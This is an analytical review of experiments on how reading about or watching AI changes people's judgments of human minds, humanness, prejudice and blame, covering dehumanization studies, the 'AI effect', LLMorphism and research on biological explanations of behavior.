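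The experiment with the superhuman robot tests the inclusion/exclusion model itself. Half of the participants read an extra paragraph saying that the robot had infrared and X-ray vision and could see through thick walls. Such a robot is too extreme to seem like a typical member of the human category, so the model predicts that people will contrast humans with it. The dehumanization scores fit this prediction. With the ordinary description, they were higher after the dance than after the parkour (3.32 versus 2.99), but with the superhuman description they were lower after the dance (2.83 versus 3.16). Kim and McGill use this reversal to argue against a rival explanation, that impressive machines make people feel inferior and so lower their opinion of humans. If that were the reason, the robot with X-ray vision should have increased dehumanization the most.

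In a separate test with 308 people, the extra paragraph did not change how much mind they saw in the robot. So the amount of mind people attribute to a machine cannot alone determine whether humans look worse or better afterward. When the two descriptions are combined, the score is about 3.08 after both the dance and the parkour. Real chatbots complicate the prediction further, because the same program may console a user and then read a 300-page report in seconds. The model doesn't predict whether people will treat such a program as roughly human or as something else entirely.

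The experiment with the three medical programs was designed to separate the effects of emotional and cognitive ability. One group read about EmpathicMind, a virtual therapist that picks up on patients' feelings. Another read about InsightMind, which analyzes brain scans and recommends treatment, and a control group read about a program that summarizes questionnaires. People rated InsightMind higher than the control program on agency but not on experience, and reading about it did not change how they rated humans. EmpathicMind was rated higher on both, and people who read about it gave strangers worse scores on the mechanistic statements than the control group did (d = 0.26). Scores on the animalistic statements did not differ significantly.

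That is good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce the effect. But the programs differed in their roles as well as their emotional ability. EmpathicMind did a therapist's job, while the other two helped doctors do theirs. Readers may have thought less of people because a machine seemed able to replace them, rather than because it seemed to feel.

In the last two experiments, participants placed both AI and a person on a line from 0 (a "pure object with no intelligence at all") to 100 (a fully developed and emotionally mature human). After the article praising AI's emotional abilities, AI's rating rose from 26.6 to 40.9 and the person's fell from 83.4 to 77.8. The gap shrank by about 20 points, mostly because participants rated AI higher. Under the formula, the emotional AI would have to make up about 13% of people's idea of a human to explain the fall in the person's rating.

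In both experiments, participants also made a choice with small real stakes. In one, they read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses before choosing which $25 gift card they wanted if they won a draw. In the other, they could give a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff.

### What the comparisons can show

None of the five experiments had a group that saw no AI, so a gap between two groups can arise because the emotional machine lowered the rating of humans or because the other machine raised it. The second explanation is quite likely, because the less favorable article about AI described machines as lacking the empathy and intuition that humans have. After reading this praise of human empathy, people might well rate a stranger's humanness at 83 when they would otherwise have said 78.

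Other texts steered readers more openly. In an experiment in the supplement, with 127 people, the favorable article suggested that devices might soon "support us emotionally better than people around us". Readers of that article then rated other people as more mechanical and cold (d = 0.68, the largest such effect in the series). This result can be explained without a theory about categories, because they had more or less read that other people are poor at emotional support. In the customer service experiment, the summary-writing assistant passed customers on to a human operator, whereas the description of the emotional assistant emphasized that it met customers' needs itself. Participants may have given more to operators because they had just read about operators doing something useful.

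The supplement contains one comparison with a product that has no AI. Kim and McGill showed 844 people a new website for buying furniture, which included an AI design assistant for half of them. The site or assistant was either humanlike, with a friendly mascot and first-person language, or plain. Participants then said how many of 5,000 bonus points, worth about $50, they would give to a housing charity if they won them.

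When the website included AI, people pledged 1,318 points after the humanlike version and 1,716 after the plain one (d = 0.23). Without AI, they pledged 1,641 and 1,401, which did not differ significantly. Adding AI did not make people less generous overall, since pledges across both versions averaged about 1,517 points with AI and 1,521 without. The humanlike assistant may have reduced pledges and the plain one may have increased them, but neither result differed significantly from the version without AI.

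Participants also had very little contact with machines. The page with the robot video moved on after 90 seconds. Nobody in any of these experiments held a conversation with a machine, so the results concern watching and reading about AI, not using it. Participants gave their answers in the same session, and Kim and McGill write that the exposure changed attitudes "at least transiently".

The line from 0 to 100 raises another problem, because its upper end describes a mentally and emotionally mature person. Participants who place a random stranger at 78 may only mean that plenty of adults are immature. The statement that a stranger would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot" is also ambiguous. After watching a robot dance, people may picture robots as warmer, and the comparison may seem less insulting. This would be recalibration, as with the back pain patient.

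Kim and McGill support their explanation with mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether an effect could pass through an intermediate step. In the gift card experiment, for example, people who read the favorable article tended to rate AI higher, people who rated AI higher tended to rate humans lower, and people who rated humans lower tended to choose Amazon. But Kim and McGill randomly assigned only the article. The later steps are correlations between questionnaire answers, and something else may have produced them.

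The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of about −0.2 between ratings of AI and ratings of humans within each group. A few careless participants could produce this weak negative correlation, because the slider always started at 50 and anyone who barely moved it would have rated AI higher and humans lower than most people did. However, carelessness would not explain why the two groups differed on average, and Kim and McGill excluded people who failed two or more attention checks.

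In the dancing experiment, people rated the robot's mind after judging the proposals for workers, so their answers about workers could have influenced their answers about the robot. In the experiment with the medical programs, perceived experience was associated with more dehumanization and perceived agency with less. Kim and McGill treat perceived experience as the mechanism and the result for agency as an artifact of the analysis. They may be right, but nothing in the analysis itself justifies treating the two differently.

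All eight experiments, including the three in the supplement, come from the same team. Several of the effects are also small for the number of people tested. If the true effects on how people rated humans were as large as those measured in the gift card and donation experiments, repeating those experiments at the same size would detect them only about 62% and 55% of the time, respectively. It would be worth having other researchers replicate the finding with larger samples before anyone relies on it. Demand effects are a lesser concern because they seem to be small in online studies like these.

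Guingrich and Graziano propose a different way machines could affect how people treat one another. They think a humanlike AI activates the same mental habits as a person does, so the way someone treats the AI carries over to people. In one study they cite, researchers followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks and reported that children who gave the assistant loud commands often used the same aggressive tone with friends and family. The study had no comparison group, so the children's tone may have had other causes. Guingrich and Graziano describe the evidence for such carry-over as limited and sometimes indirect.

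The two accounts differ on polite users. If treatment carries over from chatbots to people, someone who is kind to a humanlike chatbot should become kinder to people. On Kim and McGill's account, the chatbot should make people seem less human to any user who thinks of it as roughly human, however that user treats it. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning both how people speak to a chatbot and how emotional it seems.

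Kim and McGill also did not ask participants to blame anyone. Giving workers shakes for lunch and making them wear tracking wristbands harms them for the sake of efficiency, the kind of harm Rai and colleagues linked to dehumanization. Even if the findings hold up, they concern what people will tolerate being done to others, not whether people hold others responsible for their actions.

### How people judge those who rely on AI

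People also attribute less humanness to someone who asks an AI for advice than to someone who asks a person. In one scenario from *Extended AI Aversion*, 250 people read that a man called Zhang needed a wedding gift for a friend and asked either ChatGPT or an expert on wedding customs. They rated his humanness at 5.39 out of 7 if he asked ChatGPT and 6.03 if he asked the expert, a gap of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The gap was about 0.5 standard deviations when he needed reading for an essay and asked either ChatGPT or a professor, and about 0.3 when either an algorithm or a doctor diagnosed his symptoms in a hospital.

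These effects are larger than most of Kim and McGill's, but the scale is even closer to a measure of liking, so a low score mainly shows that participants thought less well of Zhang. The traits meant to show human nature included being friendly, sociable and trusting, as well as jealous, impatient and impulsive. The researchers scored the last three in reverse, so Zhang counted as more human if he seemed less jealous. Yet people regard jealousy as unique to humans, according to earlier work that Brennan and colleagues cite.

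Their reasons seem ordinary. Participants felt less similar to Zhang when he used ChatGPT, by 1.27 points among those who disliked AI and 0.32 among those who liked it. They also thought that asking ChatGPT was a less appropriate way to choose a gift. In a separate scenario, 200 people wrote short essays about the thoughts and feelings of a manager called James. They used fewer words about competence if he screened job applicants with an algorithm than if he invited a human specialist, but just as many about warmth. Participants were judging Zhang and James by their choices, which has always been part of folk psychology, and there is no evidence here that they had come to see people in general as machines.

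The comparisons also never include a tool other than AI, such as a book or a website, so the lower ratings may reflect disapproval of people who don't bother to ask another person. People were less willing to help Zhang turn his essay into a publication if he had used ChatGPT (4.73 out of 7, against 5.17), but in the hospital scenario they were equally willing to help him either way. The hospital text describes diagnosis by algorithm as part of the normal procedure, so participants may have seen it as less his choice and been less inclined to hold it against him.

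## How comparison with AI changes ideas of what is human

After reading about advances in AI, people rate feelings, beliefs and relationships as more essential to being human. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and McGill's finding that an emotional machine makes strangers seem less human, or with Capraro's fear that people will attribute too little mind to one another. Part of the conflict arises because some researchers asked participants about themselves, some about other people, and some about the concept "human".

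### Why people might stress what machines lack

According to social identity theory, people define their groups partly by how they differ from other groups. If another group catches up on some trait, members can keep their group distinct by deciding that other traits matter more. Psychologists call this *social creativity*. For example, students whose school starts losing at football might take more pride in its orchestra.

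In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) report a preliminary study which found that an AI program's victory over a human champion at the board game Go threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. In three further studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely than a control group to rate traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as something humans do better than machines. In another study, people who felt that humans had lost their advantage in rationality and refinement valued the emotional traits more as part of being human.

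The same traits appear on Haslam's two lists. He lists rationality and refinement among the traits that separate humans from animals, and emotional responsiveness among those that machines lack. The participants may therefore still see humans as they did before, but have answered with machines in mind when they would normally have thought of animals.

### The AI effect

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin gave this response its usual name, the *AI effect*, in five studies published in 2023 with 5,111 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) lists the 20 human attributes used in the studies. Santoro and Monin considered ten of them shared with AI, such as using language and logic, remembering things and recognizing faces. The other ten, which they considered distinctively human, were morality, spirituality, humor, culture, personality, beliefs, desires, relationships, happiness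 and love. To check the split, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI are of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 read one about the remarkable features of trees. Both groups then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that distinguish humans from AI. The researchers had also expected them to give lower ratings to the attributes humans share with AI, but they did not.

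Monin calls the increase a "bump", and it could well be small, because with groups of 400, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations is statistically significant.

Three further experiments addressed other explanations. One tested whether anthropomorphism caused the effect, since an article about AI describes something nonhuman in human terms. Another tested whether participants were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In the last, just mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect. Monin says the effect appeared every time, which makes it unlikely that such answers explain all of it, though they could explain some.

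The distinctive list includes beliefs, desires, feelings and morality, all of which folk psychology uses to explain and judge people. If the effect lasts, reading about AI might make people more attached to that part of folk psychology. But neither list includes intention, self-control or choice, which matter at least as much when people assign blame.

### Whether the distinctive traits still seem distinctive

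Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by them, and what will happen as AI comes to share more of the traits considered distinctively human.

Some ideas of what is distinctively human already look doubtful. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI created a feeling of closeness better than humans did, but only when it was labeled as human. The AI effect depends on what people think machines can do, and here the label mattered as much as the conversation. People could go on regarding relationships as distinctively human for a long time if they discount closeness whenever they know it comes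 from a machine.

Participants in the 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues thought ChatGPT was barely able to feel, so love and happiness probably still seem distinctively human to most people. This is less certain for humor and personality, and someone would have to repeat the original survey of 200 people to find out.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 920 people in China on what happens when a machine seems to have more of a trait that people value in themselves. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, a second read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more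 essential for humans").

The group that read about highly capable robots gave these abilities an average rating of 4.65, compared with 5.20 among those who read about limited robots (d = 0.59) and 5.01 among those who read nothing (d = 0.46). A second experiment with 350 people found a similar gap between those who read about highly capable robots and those who read about limited ones. Participants also rated experience, such as having desires and emotions, and these ratings were almost the same in both groups, at 6.12 and 6.19.

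This is nearly the reverse of the AI effect. Santoro and Monin's participants gave more importance to the traits that machines lack and did not change their ratings of the shared ones, while Xu and colleagues' participants gave less importance to the trait that machines had gained and did not change their ratings of the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that people had long thought machines could do some of the things on the earlier list of shared traits, such as doing computations and detecting sounds, so the importance of those traits could not fall much further. They also note that both groups in their second experiment read about robots, which may have led both to give experience more importance. Its average rating was above 6 on a seven-point scale, which left little room for a further rise.

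A simpler explanation is the rating scale. Someone who has just read that robots are good at planning may rate planning closer to the robot end because it now seems more essential to robots, even if it seems just as essential to humans as before. Santoro and Monin avoided this problem by asking only about humans.

Xu and colleagues think that people downgrade agency because the boundary between humans and machines seems to be dissolving. In their second experiment, ratings of this threat to the boundary accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. To manipulate the threat directly, they then told 330 people either that robots' behavior is enough to show humanlike agency or that it is not, because the mechanisms behind it differ. Those who read the first version rated agency as slightly less essential to humans (d of about 0.23). But that version also said that robots have agency, so the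 problem with the scale remains.

Santoro and Monin classify morality as a distinctively human trait, but Xu and colleagues classify it as one of the agency traits that robots threaten. Both teams report averages across several traits, so it is unclear whether people would care more or less about morality in humans if they began to see it in machines. The answer matters more for judgments of responsibility than people's views of logic or humor do.

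### How people rate their own minds

According to a summary in the newsletter pilyoung, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) surveyed 133 people online, with an average age of 40. Participants rated their own agency and experience, and how far each is unique to humans, before and after reading examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions. After reading the examples, they rated their own agency and experience higher, but considered both less uniquely human.

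The second result is compatible with the AI effect, because a trait can be essential without being unique. Breathing is essential to being human, for example, but dogs also breathe. After using ChatGPT, someone could come to see feelings as both less exclusive to humans and more central to a human life.

This result is harder to reconcile with Cha and colleagues, whose participants rated emotional traits as *more* uniquely human. The difference may come from the kind of AI involved. A program that plays Go gives no sign of having feelings, so people can still see emotion as what sets them apart. That is harder to do with ChatGPT, which writes fluently about grief and joy.

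The research design may also explain it. Testing the same people twice is precise because differences between people drop out. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8, testing 133 people twice measures a change about as precisely as splitting 1,330 people into two groups. But the comparison shows only that answers changed. People may answer differently the second time because they have had longer to think or have guessed the study's purpose.

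A control group would help to separate these causes. Suppose that people's ratings of their own agency rise by 0.3 points after they read ChatGPT's answers, and by 0.2 points in another group that reads an encyclopedia. ChatGPT would then be responsible for only 0.1 points:

(change with ChatGPT) − (change without it) = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1

The two kinds of rating moved in opposite directions, so a general drift toward higher numbers cannot explain both changes. Participants guessing the purpose of the study could explain both, because people who answer the same question about human uniqueness before and after a display of machine intelligence can easily work out which answer the researchers expect.

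Reading a machine's answers may also have changed participants' idea of what a low score looks like, and so raised their ratings of themselves. A control group would not rule out this recalibration. In the pilyoung summary's more psychological explanation, people protect themselves by playing down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it with themselves, but worry about human uniqueness when they compare it with people in general.

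Either way, people could rate themselves higher and still rate strangers lower. They know their own feelings directly but have to infer everyone else's, so a talking machine might make them doubt other minds but not their own. The study did not ask participants to rate how much other people think or feel, so it cannot test this.

### Robots as outsiders

Comparison with machines may also change how people see other human groups. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) argue in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* that differences of race or religion seem smaller when people have robots in mind because, unlike robots, people of every race and religion are flesh and blood. They expect this to make people feel closer to humanity as a whole and less prejudiced.

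In one of their experiments, 599 people rated how they would feel about immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation in various roles, such as marrying one of their children or serving as their doctor. Half also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and they rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100 than the other half did. This could be recalibration again, since people who also rated a robot may have used the bottom of the scale for it and moved the human groups up.

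Another experiment is harder to explain that way, because participants allocated sums of money. In it, 729 people each acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and divided bonuses among its workers. An equal split would have given each worker $100. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers on average. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap between Asian and White workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change was not statistically significant. The money was imaginary, and both gaps were small even when all the workers were human.

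Jackson and colleagues found an average reduction in prejudice of d = 0.26 across their studies. They found no overall reduction in one study, in which 583 people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time they felt anxious, or their breakfast. Those who wrote about robots placed about one more of 12 human groups in the same category as themselves, but were no less prejudiced. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the sorting task distracted participants or that the result was a fluke.

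Jackson and colleagues' data from 37 countries show the opposite of their experiments. Prejudice grew more in the countries that automated fastest over 42 years, and rising unemployment explained part of the difference. The researchers suggest that robots bring people together when they seem like another group, and divide people when they seem like an economic force that makes jobs scarce. Some automation, such as a self-checkout machine, doesn't seem much like another group. The experiments measured responses to thinking about robots for a few minutes, so the national data may be better evidence of what happens when people live with automation for decades.

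### Adjusting to a machine that seems rational

The contrast between cold machines and emotional humans also appears when people explain decisions. In the first of three preregistered studies reported in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 people rated either a typical AI or a typical person on a scale from 1 (decides by feeling) to 9 (decides by reason). AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. The midpoint is 5, so participants thought people decide by a fairly even mix of feeling and reason, and AI almost entirely by reason.

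The third study used an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. All 626 participants received an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, supposedly from either another person or an AI. A player who cares only about money should accept, but people often reject offers that seem unfair. About 49% accepted the offer from the AI, and 37% accepted the offer from the person.

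The paper suggests that people reason more coolly when they think their opponent does. It acknowledges that they may instead expect less fairness from a machine and see less point in punishing it. Rejecting an insulting offer is a way of blaming the person who made it, and someone who doesn't blame an AI has no reason to give up 10 cents by rejecting its offer. Participants also made their own choice before rating how the other player decided, so they may have described the opponent in a way that justified that choice. Neither interpretation implies that they would accept worse offers from people afterward.

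People who expect AI to judge them change how they present themselves in a similar way. The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* describes 12 studies of job applicants' self-presentation, with 13,342 participants. Applicants who believe AI is assessing them stress their analytical abilities and play down intuition and emotion, according to the Rotterdam School of Management, where one of the researchers works.

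Applicants hide the traits that supposedly set them apart from machines, which is the opposite of what social creativity would predict. But they want the job, so they describe themselves in whatever way they think the software will reward. They can do that and still believe that love matters more than logic. The comparison of human and AI assessors does not show whether repeatedly presenting themselves this way eventually changes how people see themselves.

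### Assimilation and contrast compared

The table sorts the main results by whether people judged humans as closer to the machine (assimilation) or further from it (contrast).

| Study | What participants judged | Response | What might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | The concept "human" | Contrast: emotional traits became more uniquely human | The machine excelled at reasoning and showed no feelings |
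| Santoro and Monin | The concept "human" | Contrast: distinctive traits became more essential | The article stressed AI's progress, and the comparison group read about trees |
| Xu and colleagues | The concept "human", relative to robots | Contrast: agency became less essential to humans | The machine seemed to have the trait, or the scale confused humans' needs with robots' |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Oneself | Contrast: own agency and experience rose | ChatGPT set a new standard, or people answered differently the second time |
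| Jacobs and colleagues | The concept "human" | Assimilation: both became less uniquely human | ChatGPT seemed to share the traits |
| Jackson and colleagues | Other human groups | Contrast: groups seemed closer to one another | Robots seemed like a separate group |
| Kim and McGill | People in general | Assimilation after an emotional robot, contrast after a superhuman one | The robot seemed similar to humans or too different |

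Kim and McGill's explanation, perceived similarity, would account for the difference between a Go program and ChatGPT. It fits the AI effect less well. An article about AI's rapid progress should make machines seem more like humans, but readers responded by emphasizing the differences.

The choice of comparison group may matter as much. Santoro and Monin compared reading about AI with reading about trees, while Kim and McGill compared one machine with another. Both results would occur if any mention of AI made people think more highly of humans, but an emotional machine did so less than an unemotional one. An experiment with an emotional machine, an unemotional machine and no machine could test this.

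Both findings could also be correct as they stand, because they concern different parts of a judgment. Santoro and Monin asked how much each trait matters to being human, and Kim and McGill asked how much of certain traits a stranger has. If people combine the two, a simple version for two traits would be:

humanness = (weight of warmth × warmth) + (weight of reason × reason)

Suppose people rate a reserved lawyer 40 for warmth and 80 for reason, and an absentminded nurse 80 for warmth and 40 for reason. If each trait has a weight of 0.5 in how human someone seems, both score 60. If reading about AI raises the weight of warmth to 0.6 and lowers that of reason to 0.4, the lawyer falls to 56 and the nurse rises to 64, even though their ratings for warmth and reason haven't changed. So an effect that makes people value human feeling more could also make some people seem less human, particularly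 those who keep their feelings to themselves.

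## Thinking of human minds as machines

Someone who calls childhood memories "training data" may be joking, or may have come to hold a *mechanistic self-model*, a picture of their own mind as a program whose outputs follow from its inputs. No study has yet shown that language models are spreading this picture, or that people who hold it blame one another less. The closest evidence comes from experiments on explaining behavior in terms of brains and genes. Such explanations sometimes reduce blame a little, and also make people more pessimistic about whether someone can change.

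### Borrowing a picture of the mind

The psychologist R. H. Waters introduced the word *mechanomorphism* in 1948 for the habit of interpreting human behavior in terms used for machines. As Capraro notes, Waters called it "a new term for an old mode of thought". In 1986 Linnda Caporael contrasted it with anthropomorphism, which treats a machine as humanlike. By then people had compared the mind to hydraulic systems, clocks and computers.

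Gentner and Grudin, in *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, traced this borrowing through nine issues of *Psychological Review*, about one per decade from 1894 to 1975. They found 265 metaphors for mental phenomena in 48 articles. Early psychologists often described ideas as creatures that struggle with one another, or as objects in a space. Later ones preferred what Gentner and Grudin call systems metaphors, which compare the mind to a mathematical or physical system or to a device such as a telephone switchboard. Only 5 of the 80 systems metaphors came from the three earliest issues.

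The count partly supports the idea that pictures of the mind follow technology. Some of the systems metaphors were equations, and algebra was not new. The number of metaphors also dipped between 1925 and 1945, when behaviorists discouraged talk of mental life, so psychologists' vocabulary depended on their theories as well as on new machines.

The borrowing also goes in both directions. Gentner and Grudin point out that "searching" and "retrieving" describe what people do as well as what computers do. AI researchers took "learning", "attention" and "hallucination" from descriptions of people. A person who uses one of these words about a friend may have no machine in mind, so counting AI terms in everyday speech would overstate how many people think of their own minds as machines.

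Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people outside psychology think about themselves when they use computers. In *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?*, she describes computers as "objects to think with". In her view, toys, games and simulation software influence ideas about the mind at least as much as formal theories of computation do.

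Turkle gives the example of a slip of the tongue that Sigmund Freud wrote about. The president of a parliament opened a session by declaring it closed, and Freud took the mistake to reveal what the man really wanted. A computer science student offered Turkle a different explanation. If a mind stores "closed" as "minus open", losing the minus sign is a small technical fault, like one caused by a power surge. The slip would then not be evidence of what the president wanted, and there would be no reason to hold it against him.

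Turkle's work with children suggests that calling something a machine need not have that effect. *Cyborg Babies and Cy-Dough-Plasm* describes children who judged whether a computer was alive by its apparent psychology and no longer by whether it moved. About a decade later, children had learned to call computers "just machines" but still credited them with intentions and ideas. If "machine" has come to include things with intentions, someone who grew up with computers could call people machines without denying that people act intentionally. Turkle's evidence comes from interviews and observation, so it shows what some people said about themselves but not how common such views were or whether computers caused them.

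### Capraro's two routes

Capraro uses the term *LLMorphism* for the mistaken belief that human thought works like a large language model, which is one kind of mechanomorphism. For most of history, only people could hold a conversation, so fluent speech was good evidence of a human mind. Now that chatbots are fluent too, Capraro expects some people to infer that because a language model can talk like a human, a human may think like a language model.

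The first route to this belief is analogy. When two things seem alike, people match up some of their parts and assume that others match too. For example, a chatbot and a guilty friend can both apologize gracefully. Someone who knows that the chatbot produced its apology by predicting one word after another may assume that the friend did something similar. Capraro objects that different processes can produce similar outputs. A calculator and a schoolchild both answer 56 when asked for seven times eight, but the calculator computes it in binary and the child remembers a multiplication table.

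The second route is vocabulary. People can't directly observe how they think, so they describe it in familiar terms, and "prompt", "pattern completion" and "next-token prediction" are becoming familiar. Boing Boing's *The case for thinking of yourself as a meat-based language model* (2026) describes an essay by Arturo Nereu, who has read more than 300 books in five years and remembers almost none of them in detail. He believes that they still shape his decisions, though he can't say which idea came from which book. He sees a parallel with language models but does not quite believe that people are language models. People forgot where they had learned things long before language models existed, so the comparison may have given him new words for an old experience without changing what he thinks a mind is.

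Others defend the comparison as a theory. Barenholtz, a cognitive scientist, holds that people, like language models, take in a great deal of language word by word and learn its statistics. His claim is about how people produce sentences, so someone could accept it and still think that promising to keep a secret, or regretting having told it, involves much more than choosing the next word.

Capraro lists several things that should weaken LLMorphism. People find an analogy less appealing when they notice where it fails, so reminders that humans have bodies, feelings and childhoods should help. Other views of the mind compete with the new vocabulary, and people who believe in a soul may reject the comparison outright. He also expects nurses, therapists and teachers of young children to resist it, because they constantly deal with needs that nobody has put into words. The AI effect could also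 weaken LLMorphism, because it makes people give more weight to relationships and feelings, which are among the differences Capraro wants them to keep in mind.

Capraro leaves open how experience with language models affects the belief. People who use the models more might be more prone to it, but people who understand how the models work might see more clearly where the likeness ends.

### The thinning of agency

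Of the harms Capraro fears, the one he calls *agency thinning* matters most for blame. People ordinarily treat one another as agents because they can respond to reasons, recognize obligations, foresee consequences and answer for what they did. Suppose the man who passed on his friend's secret explains that he was tired, someone asked a leading question and the words came out. That description of inputs and an output may be accurate, but it leaves out whether he remembered his promise or cared about it.

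Capraro accepts that a person can be responsible even if a mechanistic explanation of them is true. He worries that once people have that explanation, they will stop asking about intention and negligence, questions that blame, apology and forgiveness depend on.

His May 2026 paper contains hypotheses but no data. He proposes that researchers build a questionnaire to measure LLMorphism, then test whether people who score higher see less agency and responsibility in others. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published such a measurement. The closest study, by Jacobs and colleagues, came before the proposal and did not ask participants whether they think like language models. Participants' ratings of their own agency rose, which is the opposite of what agency thinning would predict, but the study had no control group.

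A related proposal is that people who often talk to sociable chatbots will gradually make themselves clearer, more consistent and more predictable so that machines can understand them. Marketing professor Inci Toral-Manson and colleagues call this "robotoid humanness" in a theoretical paper from August, described in Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026). They too have yet to test their proposal. It also concerns behavior more than belief, since a person could write like a machine to help a chatbot understand them without believing that they think like one.

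### Whether the belief is a mistake

Capraro defines LLMorphism as a biased belief, which seems premature because some likenesses between brains and language models are real. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded electrical activity from the brains of nine people as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The listeners' brains showed signs of predicting the next word, as a language model does. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people processing sentences. On some of the recordings, the best models could predict nearly all of the variation that was not noise.

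Predicting brain activity well is weaker evidence than it sounds. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and colleagues (2024) found that simple features, such as sentence length and word position, could account for much of the match between language models and brain activity in one widely used set of recordings.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models have developed strikingly humanlike representations and ways of processing information. It treats thinking as a matter of degree, so failing a hard puzzle does not prove that a model cannot think at all, any more than it would for a person. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the claim that models think like humans and the claim that they understand nothing. It argues that current models can generalize and reason in several steps within limited areas, but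 that they lack a body, do not keep learning from experience as people do, and have no stable inner state that could support humanlike understanding.

In response, Capraro agrees that human minds partly resemble machines, since humans also predict, compress information, imitate others and recombine what they have learned. He says the belief becomes biased when people treat these similarities as a general account of the human mind and ignore everything else that goes into thinking, such as emotion and living among other people.

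This answer counters the crude version of the belief, but it makes the belief hard to measure. Part of Capraro's proposed questionnaire would cover the idea that people make up explanations for their own behavior afterward. Psychologists have some evidence for that idea. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most failed to notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Someone who had read that research might score high for LLMorphism without ever having used a chatbot.

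A better test of bias would look at why people hold the belief. Researchers could show some participants a fluent chatbot conversation that gives no information about how the program works. If those participants then agreed more strongly that people think by predicting words, they would have to be reasoning from the chatbot's fluency, which is the faulty inference Capraro describes. People who changed their minds after reading the brain studies would instead be responding to evidence.

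A true belief about the mind could affect how people assign blame as much as a false one, so the dispute over whether the view of minds as machines is accurate does not settle how people will think about responsibility. The view's accuracy matters more for judging whether a changed self-image would be an improvement.

### What explanations by brains and genes do to blame

Psychologists have spent years testing what happens when people explain behavior by biology. Brain explanations are the closest tested case to comparisons with a language model, because both describe a person's action as the result of a process that nobody would blame.

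In *The Double-Edged Sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 US state trial judges a hypothetical case about a violent offender diagnosed as a psychopath. Some also read expert testimony about the biological causes of his condition. Those judges sentenced him to an average of 12.83 years in prison, about 8% less than the 13.93 years the others gave. They were also more likely to mention at least one mitigating factor (47.8%, compared with 29.7% of the others). Most judges in the study still listed factors that counted against him, since a man whose brain makes him violent may seem both less guilty and more dangerous.

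German judges reacted differently when Fuss, Dressing and Briken (2015) gave 372 of them a similar case in *Neurogenetic evidence in the courtroom*. Evidence about the offender's genes and brain led them to consider him less responsible, but they did not shorten his prison sentence on average. When the prosecution presented the evidence, about 23% ordered him committed to a psychiatric hospital, compared with about 6% otherwise.

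Research on mental illness shows the same mixture across many more experiments. In *The 'side effects' of medicalization*, Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener (2013) combined 28 experiments in which some participants read that a psychological problem had genetic or other biological causes. The table gives the average effects as standardized differences.

| What participants judged | Effect of a biological explanation |
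|---|---|
| Blame for the problem | Lower (g = −0.32) |
| Pessimism about recovery | Higher (g = 0.26) |
| How dangerous the person is | Higher (g = 0.20), though selective publication may explain this |
| Wish to keep a social distance | No consistent change |

An effect of −0.32 means that if you randomly picked one person who had read the biological explanation and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would assign more blame about 59% of the time. Haslam and Kvaale call the overall pattern "mixed blessings". They think it arises because people treat a biological cause as a fixed inner nature, which excuses a person for having a problem but also makes the problem seem permanent.

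Even the reduction in blame depends on the kind of biological explanation. Loughman and Haslam (2018), in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, combined 26 studies of explanations that refer specifically to the brain. These explanations did not reduce blame, either in experiments that assigned them at random or in studies that asked people what they already believed. In the experiments, they increased pessimism, perceived danger and the wish to keep a distance from people with a mental disorder. If comparing human minds with language models works like a brain explanation, it may have little effect on blame and more on how people expect someone to behave in the future.

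However, nearly all of this research concerns offenders or patients whose biology sets them apart, whereas LLMorphism is a belief about everybody. If a brain disorder excuses someone because other people do not have it, a mechanism that everyone shares gives nobody a special excuse. The comparison with AI could also affect pessimism differently. Developers can retrain a model, so people who think of habits as the result of training might see them as easier to change than genes.

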